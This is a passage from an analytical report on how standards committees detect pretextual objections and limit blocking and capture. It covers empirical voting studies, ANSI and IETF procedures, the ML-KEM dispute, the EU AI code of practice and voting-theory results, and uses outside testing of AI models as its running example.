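A committee also can't tell strategic motives from ordinary commercial interest by asking whether an engineer believes what she says. Jakobs found that engineers in the Wi-Fi group supported their employers' proposals, but this didn't always mean they were hiding their own opinions. The engineers who attended the meetings had most likely developed the proposals themselves, so they would have supported them anyway. One respondent remembered people who argued against their own company, sometimes without noticing. Another described very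 good engineers who worked for the best standard regardless of their company's position.

A company can object on a pretext without asking anyone to lie. It can send the security engineer who has always worried about theft instead of a colleague who worries less. Her objection will be sincere, even though the company chose her for another reason.

Treating participants as independent individuals doesn't remove their employers' influence. Baron and Kanevskaia found that working for a leading company made a person more likely to become a chair at the IETF, where people take part as individuals, but had no significant effect at 3GPP, where people openly represent companies. The study covered appointments, not votes, but it gives another reason to ask about affiliation even when someone claims to speak only as an expert.

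### What a committee can check

The most direct check is to address the stated problem and see what the objector does next. If a developer says it fears theft, the committee can let testers work on the developer's own machines so that they never hold a copy of the model. The developer should then accept the 30 days or explain why the solution doesn't work, but if it was really worried about its launch dates, it will need another reason to object. The check works better if members list in advance the changes that would win their vote, as many opponents of MB-OFDM did in the ultra-wideband dispute. A company can still defeat it by demanding something impossible, such as proof that theft will never happen, or by dropping the objection and having an ally raise a new one.

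What a company tells the committee may also conflict with what it says elsewhere. A developer that tells SC 42 it can't accept 30 days may have told a regulator that it supports long external tests, argued for them in another standards body, or told investors that testing rules won't affect its plans. Statements to investors deserve particular attention because listed companies can face legal penalties for misleading them. An inconsistency may be innocent if the statements concern different rules or come from departments that don't talk to each other. A careful company can also keep its own statements vague and leave the strong claims to a trade association.

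A developer that calls 30 days of testing unworkable while voluntarily giving a government agency 45 days should explain the difference. Its own practice shows that 30 days is possible, but 30 days could still be expensive, and one trusted agency could still be safer than ten outside firms. If committees use voluntary testing as evidence against the companies that do it, those companies also have a reason to do less of it or keep it secret.

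Asking a member for alternative text, such as the advertisers offered in the Do Not Track dispute, helps to show whether it wants a different rule or no rule. But a company with several lawyers can easily produce a text, and even a vague phrase like "adequate external testing" counts as one. Failure to offer a text isn't evidence of dishonesty either, because a member may sincerely think no rule is needed.

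Timing is probably the weakest sign. If a company objects two weeks before the final ballot to a clause that hasn't changed in two years, it may be trying to stall. But the objection may also have been prompted by a recent event, such as the theft of a model the month before, or the objector may be a consumer group that couldn't afford to attend earlier. Large companies can avoid suspicion by raising every objection they can think of at the start, which slows the committee.

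An independent test of the technical claim is the most useful check, although it reveals little about motive. If a developer objects that giving testers access would expose its model to theft, the committee could ask a security firm to try to steal the model through that access. The objection is sound if the firm succeeds, even if the developer raised it as a pretext, and a failed attempt may mean only that the developer was honestly mistaken. Either result helps the committee decide whether to adopt the rule. A company can frustrate the test by refusing access, disputing the method, or making claims that only its own confidential data could confirm.

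### What recorded votes show

Ranganathan and Rosenkopf analysed votes in three INCITS subcommittees that wrote standards for connecting disks and other devices to computers. The data covered 9,120 votes cast by 135 companies in 241 ballots between 1994 and 2008. They scored each vote by how much opposition it expressed: 0 for a plain yes, 1 for an abstention, 2 for a yes with comments and 3 for a no. INCITS members had to address the comments attached to negative votes even after a ballot passed, so a small minority could delay a standard.

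To measure what each company had at stake, Ranganathan and Rosenkopf read announcements of alliances between companies and sorted them by purpose. Of the ties between members, 38% were research ties, for developing new technology, and 62% were commercial ties, for selling or combining existing products. They then counted how many ties of each kind a company had with other members. A company with many research ties probably had technology close to whatever the committee would choose. A company with many commercial ties had already invested in making its products work with its partners' products, and a common standard would give its rivals the same benefit.

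Research ties and commercial ties had opposite effects. A company's odds of withholding a plain yes fell by 41% with each one-unit increase in the research measure (about two standard deviations) and rose by 85% with each one-unit increase in the commercial measure (about 1.3 standard deviations). Ranganathan and Rosenkopf found no significant effect when they combined the two kinds of tie into one measure.

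They also calculated that a company with many commercial ties and few research ties was about three times as likely to withhold a plain yes as a company with the opposite profile. But the two measures have a correlation of 0.84, so few companies can have fitted either profile. A simpler comparison split companies into those above and below average on each measure. There, the odds differed by only about 50% between the two profiles, and the estimates were significant only at the lenient 10% level.

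The study rules out some simple explanations. It accounted for some companies always objecting more than others and for some ballots being more controversial. It accounted less well for what each ballot was about, because that would have required reading several thousand patents and sets of minutes. Ranganathan and Rosenkopf substituted two measures, a company's attendance at the relevant working group and its patents on the standard's technology. Companies with higher attendance were less likely to vote a plain yes. They may have had more to lose, or may have understood the draft's faults better.

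A second study of the same subcommittees looked at how companies argued before they voted. In *Competition–cooperation interplay during multifirm technology coordination*, Ranganathan, Ghosh and Rosenkopf (2018) used software to score the tone of 31,406 e-mails from 115 companies. Words like "excellent" raised the score, and words like "disagree" and "uncertain" lowered it. They measured how much two companies' technologies overlapped by counting the earlier patents both cited, and measured rivalry by counting the product categories both sold in.

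Ranganathan and colleagues found that, among companies whose technologies overlapped heavily with other members', those with more product rivals were more positive about the emerging standard (a coefficient of 0.24 standard deviations of tone), while those that sold a wider range of complementary products were more negative (−0.28). They suggest that a company in a crowded market wants a standard so that the market will grow, while a company that sells a complete system loses an advantage when all companies' products work together.

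The result for rivalry depends on how one defines a rival. With broader product categories, the coefficient fell from 0.24 to less than 0.01. Ranganathan and colleagues think broad categories group together companies that don't really compete. That is plausible, but it means a committee member who knows only that two companies are in the same industry can't predict much about how they will argue.

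The study also examined agreement in 254 ballots. Votes were more uniform when some companies were much better connected than others, and when some had much more experience of alliances with several partners. An increase of one standard deviation in the first difference raised agreement by 0.32 standard deviations, and the same increase in the second raised it by 0.47. This suggests that some objections were resolved by bargaining. It doesn't show that those objections were pretexts, because a member with a sincere objection can also accept a compromise.

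Together, the studies show that what a company stands to lose helps predict how it votes and argues. They can't show how often companies give false reasons, because a company giving honest reasons would behave in much the same way. An engineer who writes "disagree" because a connector overheats gets the same score as one who writes it to protect a product. Ranganathan and colleagues also assume that an engineer's tone reflects the employer's interests, which may not hold if some engineers argue against their employers.

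### How much should a sign count?

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 objections are pretextual and 800 are honest, and that the committee addresses the stated ground of every one. If 60% of the pretextual objections persist, and 15% of the honest ones persist because some members don't think the solution works, then 120 of each kind remain. An objection that persists is therefore as likely to be honest as pretextual. These rates are invented, but they show how to combine the evidence.

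| Objections | Pretextual | Honest | Share pretextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Persist after the committee meets their stated ground | 120 | 120 | 50% |
| Persist and show a second independent sign | 72 | 18 | 80% |

Persistence raises the probability of pretext only to 50%, even though it is four times as common among pretextual objections, because there were four times as many honest objections to begin with. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of pretext start at 1 to 4, and persistence multiplies them by 60/15, or 4, which makes them even. A second sign of the same strength multiplies them by 4 again, to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

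The second calculation works only if the signs are independent, so that honest objections that persist are no more likely than other honest ones to show the second sign. That might be true of an inconsistent statement to investors, but it is less likely for a failure to offer alternative text, because a member that honestly believes no rule can be safe will both persist and have no text to offer. If half of the persistent honest objections show the second sign, instead of 15%, the committee is left with 72 pretextual objections and 60 honest ones, and the probability of pretext is only 55%.

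The starting rate matters just as much. If only 5% of objections are pretextual, one sign raises the probability of pretext to 17% and two independent signs raise it to 46%. A committee that starts out more suspicious of large companies will reach 80% on much less evidence than one that doesn't.

Companies can also weaken a sign once they know about it. If they learn to withdraw pretextual objections more often, so that only 30% persist, persistence raises the probability that an objection is pretextual from 20% to 33%. Withdrawn objections can also be pretextual, as 80 of the 760 were in the original example.

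The committee has to weigh wrongly dismissing honest objections against missing pretextual ones. Dismissing every objection that shows even one sign would wrongly dismiss 120 honest ones. Requiring two signs would reduce that number to 18 but miss 128 of the 200 pretextual objections.

### Should a committee judge motives at all?

Engineers have argued about this question for more than a century. Yates and Murphy, in *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting*, describe an 1898 meeting of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, which wanted to standardise tests for generators, motors and transformers. Cary Hutchinson, an MIT professor, wanted to keep manufacturers' engineers off the committee because he thought they would naturally favour their own companies. Charles Steinmetz of General Electric replied that the members should be people of such standing that no one could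 question their impartiality.

The institute appointed two professors, two men from General Electric and two engineers from power companies, which bought the equipment. If the General Electric men favoured their employer, the power company engineers had a reason to resist, so the institute didn't have to decide who was right about human nature. The categories weren't perfect, since one of the professors, Francis Crocker, also owned a manufacturing company.

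This kind of balance protects a committee without requiring it to judge anyone's motives, but only if the other side attends. A few years later, critics called a draft standard for iron and steel the "Manufacturers' Specification" and said it was too lenient. William Webster, who chaired the responsible subcommittee, blamed engineers from outside the steel industry for being too busy to attend. The steelmakers may have argued in good faith and still got a lenient standard.

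The best reason not to judge motives is that a pretextual objection may still point to a real risk, which a committee could miss by dismissing it. The Intel engineer's complaint about Qualcomm's consultants in 802.20 led to useful discoveries, but a company could just as easily use a false complaint to discredit a rival's good objection. And if engineers expect to be accused whenever they mention cost, they will learn to talk about security instead, and the committee will hear more pretexts.

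Motives still matter. If the committee spends six months solving a theft problem the developer never had, the developer will still oppose the rule. If the committee knew about the launch schedule, it could instead offer 20 days or allow testing to begin before the final version is ready. Motives also matter when only the developer can check its own claim. If it says confidential records show several attempted thefts, the other members have to decide how far to trust it, and its past behaviour is relevant.

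A committee can decide on reasons alone when every member can examine the evidence, or when an independent expert can examine it for them. The IETF's practice of weighing the reasons for an objection, instead of counting its supporters, suits this situation. If a developer won't let even an expert bound by confidentiality see the records behind its claim, the committee can give the claim less weight without accusing anyone of lying. It should apply the same rule to a charity that makes a claim it won't let anyone check.

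A standards committee should respond differently to hidden clients and hired voters, because it can punish the conduct without deciding why anyone did it. It can ask a consultant who paid her and suspend her vote if she refuses to answer. It usually can't force a company to hand over internal e-mails about its motives, though a court in a competition case sometimes can.

Reasons alone can't settle a disagreement about values. Suppose everyone accepts that ten more days of testing would cost the developer $2 million and find one more serious fault in every five models. The developer may think this isn't worth the money, while a consumer group may think it obviously is. No independent test can show which is right, and neither side needs a pretext to defend its position. The result then depends on who has a vote and how many votes the rule needs.

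## Which committee procedures limit blocking and capture?

The oldest way to keep a committee from being one-sided is to divide its seats between companies that sell a product and companies that buy it. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces this practice to the International Association for Testing Materials, which in 1898 wanted its committees split nearly equally between producers and consumers. The consumers were mostly industrial buyers, such as railways buying steel. Most large standards bodies now have some rule or goal on balance, but few enforce it with numerical requirements.

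### Balance between interest categories

ANSI accredits more than 200 organisations to write American National Standards. Under its *Essential Requirements*, a committee working on a safety-related standard counts as balanced if no interest category, such as producers or users, has more than one third of the members. For other standards, no category should have a majority.

A committee that fails ANSI's "historical" membership criteria must try to recruit members from the missing categories, but it doesn't have to succeed (ANSI, 2025). ANSI also forbids any category, person or organisation to dominate the process, but it requires a test for dominance only if someone with a direct interest complains in writing. From 1974, a management board checked each committee's membership list against the limit, but ANSI dropped the compulsory version in 1983. The current rules were still in effect, unchanged,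 in February 2026 (ANSI, 2026).

The one-third limit complements a two-thirds vote, which ANSI gives as an example of a measure of consensus. On a safety committee of 30, producers can hold ten seats. If everyone votes, a draft needs 20 votes, so the ten producers can neither pass a draft alone nor block one that all the others support. But if the producers vote against a draft and one of the other 20 members abstains, it gets at most 19 of 29 votes, or 65.5%, and fails.

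ASTM International, which writes standards for materials and products, has a firmer rule. A committee can't ballot a standard until its users, consumers and general-interest members together have at least as many votes as its producers. Producers can still hold half the votes, which is more than ANSI's limit for safety standards allows. The Digital Video Broadcasting project, a consortium, reserves seats on its governing body for four groups, including broadcasters and manufacturers. Decisions need a majority in each group, so manufacturers can't outvote broadcasters, but any one group can block a decision that the other three support.

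All these rules depend on putting members in the right category. ANSI created a Consumer Council in 1967 to review standards that affected consumers, and the retailer Sears Roebuck had a seat on it. In 1978, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission complained that standards bodies assumed government officials, engineers and academics could speak for consumers. ANSI now says members, including consultants, are typically classified by the interests of their employers or sponsors. It also forbids standards bodies from inventing categories to get around the balance requirements.

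In AI, "user" may be the hardest category to define. A start-up that builds its product on a frontier developer's model is a user, but it may also depend on that developer for access and a good price. If four of the ten users on the 30-member committee are in this position and vote with the ten producers, together they have 14 votes, and 11 are enough to block.

Quotas also seldom apply to the people who write the text, as the Federal Trade Commission's staff pointed out in 1983. The law professor Robert Hamilton had already observed that small expert groups, mostly from industry, did much of ASTM's detailed drafting. Baron and colleagues doubt that mandatory quotas achieve their goals. ISO told its national members in 2019 not to use them, because technical fields differ too much for one general rule.

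There is still a good argument for balance. On a mixed committee, a company that wants its own design in the standard has to persuade people who have no stake in that design. A quota can't guarantee that the committee includes such people, but a committee made up entirely of producers excludes them.

### Disclosure and recusal

A committee can't classify its members without knowing who pays them. Under ANSI's rules, interested parties can ask for the name, affiliation and interest category of every voting member, and for the sponsor of any member who takes part as an individual. This information was missing in IEEE 802.20, and it takes little effort to collect.

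But the definitions leave gaps. An "affiliation" is the organisation a member represents, which may not be the member's employer, so an engineer employed by a developer could be listed under a trade association. A "sponsor" is an organisation that pays specifically for someone's participation, so a developer's general grant to a think tank might not appear. Members must also disclose other funding, but the stated purpose is to check their category rather than to inform the public.

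Disclosure is useful even when it doesn't prove bias. Baron and colleagues state that Qualcomm helps fund the research centre where Baron works, and that Contreras has been legal counsel to the IETF. A reader who knows this can be a little more careful with the article's favourable description of the IETF without dismissing the rest.

Recusal, where someone with a conflict of interest stands aside from a decision, suits chairs and appeal judges better than ordinary members, whose knowledge the committee needs. A chair who wrote a draft shouldn't decide whether its critics have had a proper answer.

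The IETF's Transport Layer Security (TLS) group maintains the encryption behind secure websites. In 2025, Deirdre Connolly, one of its three chairs, recused herself from a decision to adopt a draft because she had co-written it (Bernstein, 2025, *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*). The other two chairs made the decision, so her colleagues were still judging her work.

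### Corporate groups and newcomers

The IETF allows at most two people with the same affiliation on its nominating committee, which selects the organisation's leaders. It draws ten people at random from qualified volunteers and replaces anyone who would exceed that limit. Without the limit, a company that supplied 30% of a large pool of volunteers would get at least three of the ten seats about 62% of the time.

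A rule of one vote per corporate group goes further because it also covers subsidiaries, but its effect depends on how the group is defined. If a group means companies with the same majority owner, a cloud company that owns 30% of a frontier developer and the developer itself would each have a vote, even though the cloud company profits from the developer's success. Lowering the ownership threshold to 20% would give them a single vote, but it could also take away a start-up's vote because a large company had once invested in it. Neither definition covers companies that are merely allies.

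A waiting period limits recruitment just before a ballot. A six-month wait would have excluded most or all of the 11 late upgrades from the participating members' count in the first OOXML ballot.

A waiting period before new members can vote disadvantages people who find out late that a standard affects them. A disability charity that hears about a draft standard on hiring systems a month before the ballot would have no vote, while a company with a standards department can register its people years ahead. An accredited American body might have trouble justifying a long wait, since ANSI doesn't allow unreasonable restrictions on voting membership.

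### Paid places for public-interest members

Reserving a seat for consumers doesn't help if no consumer group can afford to send anyone. ASTM began funding consumer representatives in the 1970s, the Internet Society pays for people from developing countries to take part in the IETF, and EU grants support consumer groups and trade unions. Baron and colleagues conclude that these efforts haven't produced significant participation in most standards work. Funding covers travel and time, but few people outside the industry have the technical knowledge, and professional standards writers may ignore those who do attend.

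Membership fees may keep smaller organizations out of a consortium altogether. Updegrove (2006), in *Standards Stakeholders*, put top-tier dues at typically $10,000 to $50,000, and as much as $1 million in the most ambitious consortia. Updegrove, a lawyer who helps set up consortia, advises them to reserve some board seats for groups with smaller budgets, such as end users or small software companies, but admits that they don't always follow this advice.

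A board seat may give a consumer representative more influence than a funded place in a working group, because the board decides which projects begin. But if a consortium's founders choose the representative, they can replace one who objects too often. It would be safer to let an outside federation of consumer groups choose, and to pay the representative from a fund the founders can't cut during the term.

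### Judging reasons instead of counting people

The rules described so far are meant to bring in the right participants, whereas the IETF tries to make the number of participants matter less. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), a non-binding memo also known as RFC 7282, explains how this should work.

A working group has to address every technical objection, but it doesn't have to accommodate them all. Addressing an objection means considering it properly and giving a reason for changing the text or leaving it alone. If the chair finds that the group has done this, there can be rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees.

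Suppose 100 people support a protocol, and five warn that it will overload the network. If no one answers the warning, there is no consensus. Resnick also describes the reverse case. An engineer wants a group of about six active experts to adopt a new algorithm that runs especially well on the engineer's own hardware, but the others explain why they prefer the established one. The engineer then gets 100 people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, to write in support. If none of them replies when the chair asks for new information, the chair can declare rough consensus for the established algorithm, with five people in favour and 100 against.

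Requiring a group to answer every serious technical objection makes recruiting voters much less useful. Trading objections doesn't work either, because two members who agree to stop criticising each other's proposals leave both technical problems unsolved. The rule also gives some protection against being outlasted. If a charity raises a serious problem and then can't afford to keep attending, the group still has to answer it.

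But a persistent objector can take up a lot of the group's time, and the chair has to decide what counts as an answer. Resnick concedes that the case of the 100 colleagues would be very hard for a chair to decide and even harder for an appeals body.

### One objection at the IETF

The draft that Connolly co-wrote shows how hard this can be. It lets two computers agree on an encryption key using only ML-KEM, a method designed to resist quantum computers. Critics preferred a hybrid that combines ML-KEM with an older method, because a recorded conversation would stay secret even if one of the two later failed. They argued that removing the second layer of protection was an unnecessary risk, though they didn't claim that ML-KEM was broken.

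The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein complained about the draft's adoption in June 2025. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the chairs found no consensus to publish, and that they declared rough consensus on 19 July 2026 after a third round of comments.

In response to the objections, the chairs agreed to add a warning about random numbers and a definition stating that the IETF took no position on whether the method was suitable. One earlier critic wrote that a revised draft had resolved his technical objections. Another cryptographer, Tanja Lange, wrote that the group had addressed none of hers.

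The chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise, although one of the chairs, Joseph Salowey, wrote that raw counts alone don't establish rough consensus. A European Commission official asked how they had arrived at the figure. Salowey answered that the e-mails were public, that no threshold defined rough consensus, and that the chairs wouldn't release any further analysis.

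Ivezic, a security consultant, thinks the decision to publish was defensible but criticises how the chairs justified it. They didn't explain how they chose the experts or why they considered each main objection answered. The second omission is more serious under RFC 7282, which calls for a reasoned explanation to the person whose objection the group rejects.

The chairs also created something like an unwritten waiting period by giving extra weight to existing participants. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, a thread on a cryptography mailing list, one person argued that the chairs could ignore dozens of people who had joined in July just to object. Another replied that the forum was open to all and IETF policy didn't rank participants. Resnick's test seems better than either position because it depends on what newcomers know rather than when they joined.

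A campaigner in the same thread alleged that the previous round had gone 22 to 21 against publication and that Bernstein's messages now needed a chair's approval, which could take two business days. The stated reason was a copyright footnote. The restriction may have been justified, but a chair who both judges objections and controls when they appear has a great deal of power, and a company that captured that chair would have little need for votes.

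### Formal objections and appeals

The W3C gives the final decision to people outside the working group. Suppose one of its groups were writing the 30-day testing rule, and an engineer still thought that outside access made theft too likely. She could register a Formal Objection with her technical reasons and the changes that would satisfy her. If W3C staff tried and failed to negotiate a solution, the objection would go to the Council, which since 2023 has consisted of the chief executive and the members of two standing groups, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group.

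The Council can uphold an objection or overrule it, and it publishes its reasons. If it found that testing on the developer's own machines solved the theft problem, it would overrule her objection. More people take part in this decision than in the IETF's first step, and the published reasons let both sides criticise specific points. But the W3C's member organisations elect most of the people on those two groups, and many of them work for companies with their own products to protect.

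ANSI relies more on written answers and appeals. Its accredited bodies must tell each objector in writing what they did about the objection and why. They must also show unresolved objections to the voting members, who can then change their votes. An objector who is still dissatisfied can appeal on procedural grounds, including whether a technical issue got a fair hearing. The body doesn't have to hear appeals on the technical merits. The person appealing must show harm. Any appeal fee must be fixed and reasonable, and the person appealing must be able to request a waiver.

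Even an unsuccessful appeal can cause delay, because an ANSI-accredited body must finish its own appeals process before it submits its final evidence of consensus. At the IETF, people have also used the threat of an appeal as pressure. The IETF's *Document Action* for a related draft on digital signatures records an appeal against publication and private threats to appeal if the IETF didn't publish.

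Bernstein's appeals show that an appeal may check very little. His first formal appeal went to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF documents. The two security area directors recused themselves. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG found no process failure by those directors but declined to directly address the complaint about adoption. Bernstein appealed again two weeks later, and the IESG (2025) objected that his appeal contained text that broke its rules.

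The Internet Architecture Board, which hears appeals from the IESG, denied his most recent appeal on 30 June 2026. In a clarification reposted in the mailing-list thread, the board said it had not found that the chairs exceeded their discretion. Staying within discretion is a lower standard than being right. An appeals body applying this standard may catch a chair who ignores the rules, but is unlikely to catch one who consistently uses discretion to favour an employer.

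The appeals didn't stop the draft either. The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) invited final comments until 13 August, 14 months after Bernstein's first complaint.

### Deadlines and defaults

The effect of a deadline depends on what happens if members still disagree when it passes. When ISO and IEC cancel a project that has run out of time, no standard is published, so a member that wants no standard only has to keep the argument going until then.

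Suppose a developer wants 10 days of outside testing and the testers want 30. Each side likes a rule less the further it is from the number of days it wants, and no rule counts as zero days. If the default is no rule, the developer will accept anything up to 20 days, because 20 is as far from 10 as zero is. The testers will accept anything above zero, so the two sides should settle between 10 and 20 days. If the default is 30 days, the testers have no reason to accept less, and the rule will be 30 days.

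A default that favours the standard makes blocking harder but gives power to whoever writes the default text. If the developer's employees wrote a ten-day default, they could capture the rule and then refuse to negotiate. Common specifications under the AI Act are safer in this respect because the European Commission would write them.

ANSI uses a modest version of this idea at the start of a project. If someone objects within 30 days that a proposed standard duplicates or conflicts with an existing one, the objector and the body developing the standard must meet within 90 days of the comment deadline. The body can't put its draft out for public review until they have met. But if it tried in good faith to arrange the meeting and the meeting didn't take place, it can go ahead, so an objector can't delay the draft indefinitely by staying away. The outcome of the meeting isn't binding unless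 the body agrees to make it so.

### A code without a participant vote

The European Union gave participants no vote on its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code helps providers show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write it, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment on successive drafts. Frontier developers took part but could not block the text by voting against it.

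Removing the vote didn't give everyone the same influence. Developers had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which also campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access while civil society groups had far fewer chances to make their case. The workshops had a practical purpose, because the companies had to explain what they could implement. But when a few people write the text, a private conversation with one of them may give a company more influence than a vote would. Publishing the minutes and offering other groups equivalent meetings would have reduced that advantage.

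Companies could also refuse to sign. Meta did, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not those on transparency and copyright.

Refusing to sign the code gave a company less power than a veto over its drafting would have. Meta's refusal didn't prevent Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft from signing, whereas a successful blocking vote would have left every company without a code. Meta also remained subject to the AI Act and had to show compliance in another way, as did xAI for the two chapters it rejected.

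The threat of refusal can still affect the text before anyone signs. If chairs think three large developers will reject a 30-day rule, they may write ten days instead to keep those developers in. How much the chairs concede should depend on what happens to a company that stays out. The threat is weak if the company would still face the same legal duties, along with closer scrutiny. It is stronger if no law backs the scheme, because a company that refuses to join then escapes the rule completely.

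Dividing the code into chapters let xAI accept the safety commitments without accepting the copyright ones, which an all-or-nothing code might have prevented. But if every company can choose its chapters, each will be tempted to leave out the one it would find most burdensome.

| Abuse | Procedure that limits it | New weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One interest fills the committee | Limits on each interest category | Members may be in the wrong category, and a required majority in each category gives every category a veto |
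| Consultants hide their clients | Disclosure of employers and funders | Money can pass through associations or general grants |
| An officer judges their own draft | Recusal | Close colleagues may make the decision |
| A company votes through its subsidiaries | One vote per corporate group | Part-owned companies and allies can still vote together |
| New members join just before a ballot | A waiting period | Latecomers with a real interest have no vote |
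| Poorer members drop out | Paid places | The representative may depend on whoever pays |
| A minority blocks without a good reason, or a majority ignores a good one | Consensus judged on reasons | The chair has great power |
| A chair misjudges consensus | A council or appeals body | Appeals cause delay, and the reviewers may defer to the chair |
| A member stalls | A deadline with a default outcome | Whoever writes the default gains power |
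| Companies vote down rules on themselves | Independent drafters | Companies lobby the drafters privately or refuse to sign |

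## Can a voting rule make honest voting pay?

Rules on balance and disclosure change who takes part in a ballot, but members can still vote strategically, against their true preferences. A committee could look for a voting rule under which a member's best vote is always an honest one. Economists and philosophers have searched for such rules since at least the 1970s, and their best-known result is discouraging.

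### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards lying. Their theorem covers rules that always pick a single winner, without using chance, from at least three outcomes that could win. If no voter can ever gain by lying under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins (Endriss, 2024, *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*). The theorem also requires that voters be free to rank the outcomes in any order (Bonifacio, 2023, *Trade-off between manipulability and dictatorial power*).

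Suppose seven members choose between 10, 30 and 90 days of outside testing, and the option with the most votes wins. Three want 10 days, two want 30 and two want 90. If everyone votes honestly, 10 days wins with three votes. But the two members who want 90 days would rather have 30 than 10, so they can vote for 30 and make it win by four votes to three.

The theorem doesn't imply that lying usually helps the voter. These two members needed a good idea of how the other five would vote, and a member who guesses wrong can end up with a worse result than honest voting would have given.

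Each condition of the theorem also suggests a way around it. With only two outcomes, honest voting is safe under a simple majority or a 75% rule, because a no vote can only make a proposal more likely to fail. Standards ballots ask for a yes or a no, but the whole process has at least three outcomes. A developer may therefore vote no on a 30-day rule it could accept, in the hope of a ten-day draft.

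A committee can also make honest voting safe by drawing one ballot at random and adopting the option written on it, since no member then has a reason to write down anything but its favourite. But governments are unlikely to base a law on a testing period chosen at random.

### The median rule

A more practical way around the theorem is a rule that works for a limited range of preferences. Members have single-peaked preferences if each has an ideal number of days and likes a result less the further it is from that number in either direction. The committee can then ask all members for their ideal numbers and adopt the median.

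Suppose five members want testing periods of 10, 20, 30, 45 and 90 days. The median is 30, and it stays 30 if the first member claims to want 0. That member could change the result only by claiming more than 30, which would make the period longer. The members who want 10 and 20 days can't gain by lying together either, because both are already below the median. If the committee took the average instead, the first member's lie would reduce the result from 39 days to 37. The member who wants 90 could respond by claiming 200, and the average would soon depend on who exaggerated most.

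Members can vote honestly just as safely if the committee always picks another fixed position in the list. For example, the second-lowest number is 20 days, and four of the five members want at least that much. Requiring such broad support for a strict rule produces a weaker one, so a company that helps choose the position can influence every later result.

The median rule doesn't prevent packing. If the developers recruit two new members who want ten days, the median falls from 30 days to 20. With four recruits, it falls to ten. Nobody has to lie, so the median rule needs the same protection against late arrivals as an ordinary ballot.

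Preferences may not be single-peaked either. A developer might like no testing best but prefer 45 days to 30, because customers would trust only the longer test. If its honest answer is 0 and the others want 20, 30, 45 and 90, the median is 30. By claiming 90, it raises the median to 45, which it prefers. A real testing rule also has to cover who does the testing and what they can see. A developer that would accept 60 days on its own machines but only ten elsewhere has no single number to report.

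### Storable votes

The median also doesn't reflect how much members care. A developer that wants ten days might lose $20 million a year under a 30-day rule or hardly notice it, and the median would be the same.

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes for committees that make a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each member gets a stock of votes and can use several on one decision, which leaves fewer for other decisions. The side with the most votes wins. Her inspiration was the European Central Bank's governing council, which meets regularly to decide whether to change interest rates.

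*An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested the method on 182 students at Caltech and UCLA, in groups of two, three or six. Each group made two or three decisions in a row. Each student saw on a computer how much a win on the current decision was worth and chose how many votes to use.

Casella and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0 meant tossing a coin whenever members disagreed and 100 meant always favouring the side with more at stake. In groups of two, storable votes scored 38 points higher than one vote per decision would have. They scored four points higher in groups of six, but three points lower in groups of three. The gain was largest for pairs because ordinary voting can't settle a disagreement between two people. Majority rule already works well in a group of three, and storable votes let a member who has saved votes outvote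 the other two on the last decision without caring much about it.

The students rarely followed the theoretically best strategy exactly. Most used more votes when they had more to gain, and on average this achieved 93% of the available improvement over ordinary voting. But the experiment didn't allow anyone to vote against their preferred side, so it shows that people can use votes sensibly, not that they would vote honestly. It also reshuffled the groups after each series, which made it hard to trade favours, whereas members of a standards committee may meet for years.

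Storable votes mainly help a minority with strong opinions. In the model in *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008), the minority wins only if it cares a lot and the majority cares little. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used survey answers from student elections at Columbia University to simulate the effect of one bonus vote. A minority with particularly intense preferences had a 15–30% chance of winning at least one contest. When it won, there was an 85–95% chance that the voters as a whole were better off.

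On a standards committee, the minority could be a disability charity or a developer with an expensive product to protect. The method would help both, but it would give the developer less power than a blocking minority has under a 75% rule, where it can defeat every proposal it dislikes.

### Linked decisions and a budget of vetoes

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved a more general result about budgets. In one of their examples, two members are each for or against a decision, with a strength of one or two. If they make only one decision, both will claim a strength of two. If they make 100 similar decisions and each strength is equally common, the rule can require each member to claim a strength of two exactly 50 times. A member that uses one of these claims on a minor matter won't have it for an important one, so it does best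 by being as truthful as the quota allows.

As the number of linked decisions grows, the loss from dishonesty and from imperfect quotas approaches zero. Jackson and Sonnenschein put the loss on the order of 1/√K for K decisions, so halving it takes roughly four times as many. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) later loosened one bound in the original paper, but the main theorem still holds.

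A standards committee doesn't make 100 independent copies of the same decision. A rule on outside testing, for example, affects what a rule on security should require. The organiser would also have to know in advance how often each member really cares strongly.

Jackson and Sonnenschein's protection against collusion would also cause problems. With more than two members, their method replaces a group's claims with random ones if they match too closely to be independent. Frontier developers sell similar products and may honestly dislike the same rules, in which case the method would treat their honest answers as collusion.

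A simpler budget limits the number of vetoes. Suppose four safety rules come up during a year and each developer can veto only one of them. A developer learns what a rule will cost it only when that rule comes up, and any amount from zero to $20 million is equally likely.

A developer that still has its veto at the fourth rule will use it and save $10 million on average. It should therefore veto the third rule only if that rule costs more than $10 million. A developer that reaches the third rule with its veto then expects to save $12.5 million, because half the time it vetoes a rule that costs $15 million on average, and half the time it waits and saves $10 million on average. So it should veto the second rule only if that rule costs more than $12.5 million and, by the same reasoning, the first only if it costs more than about $13.9 million.

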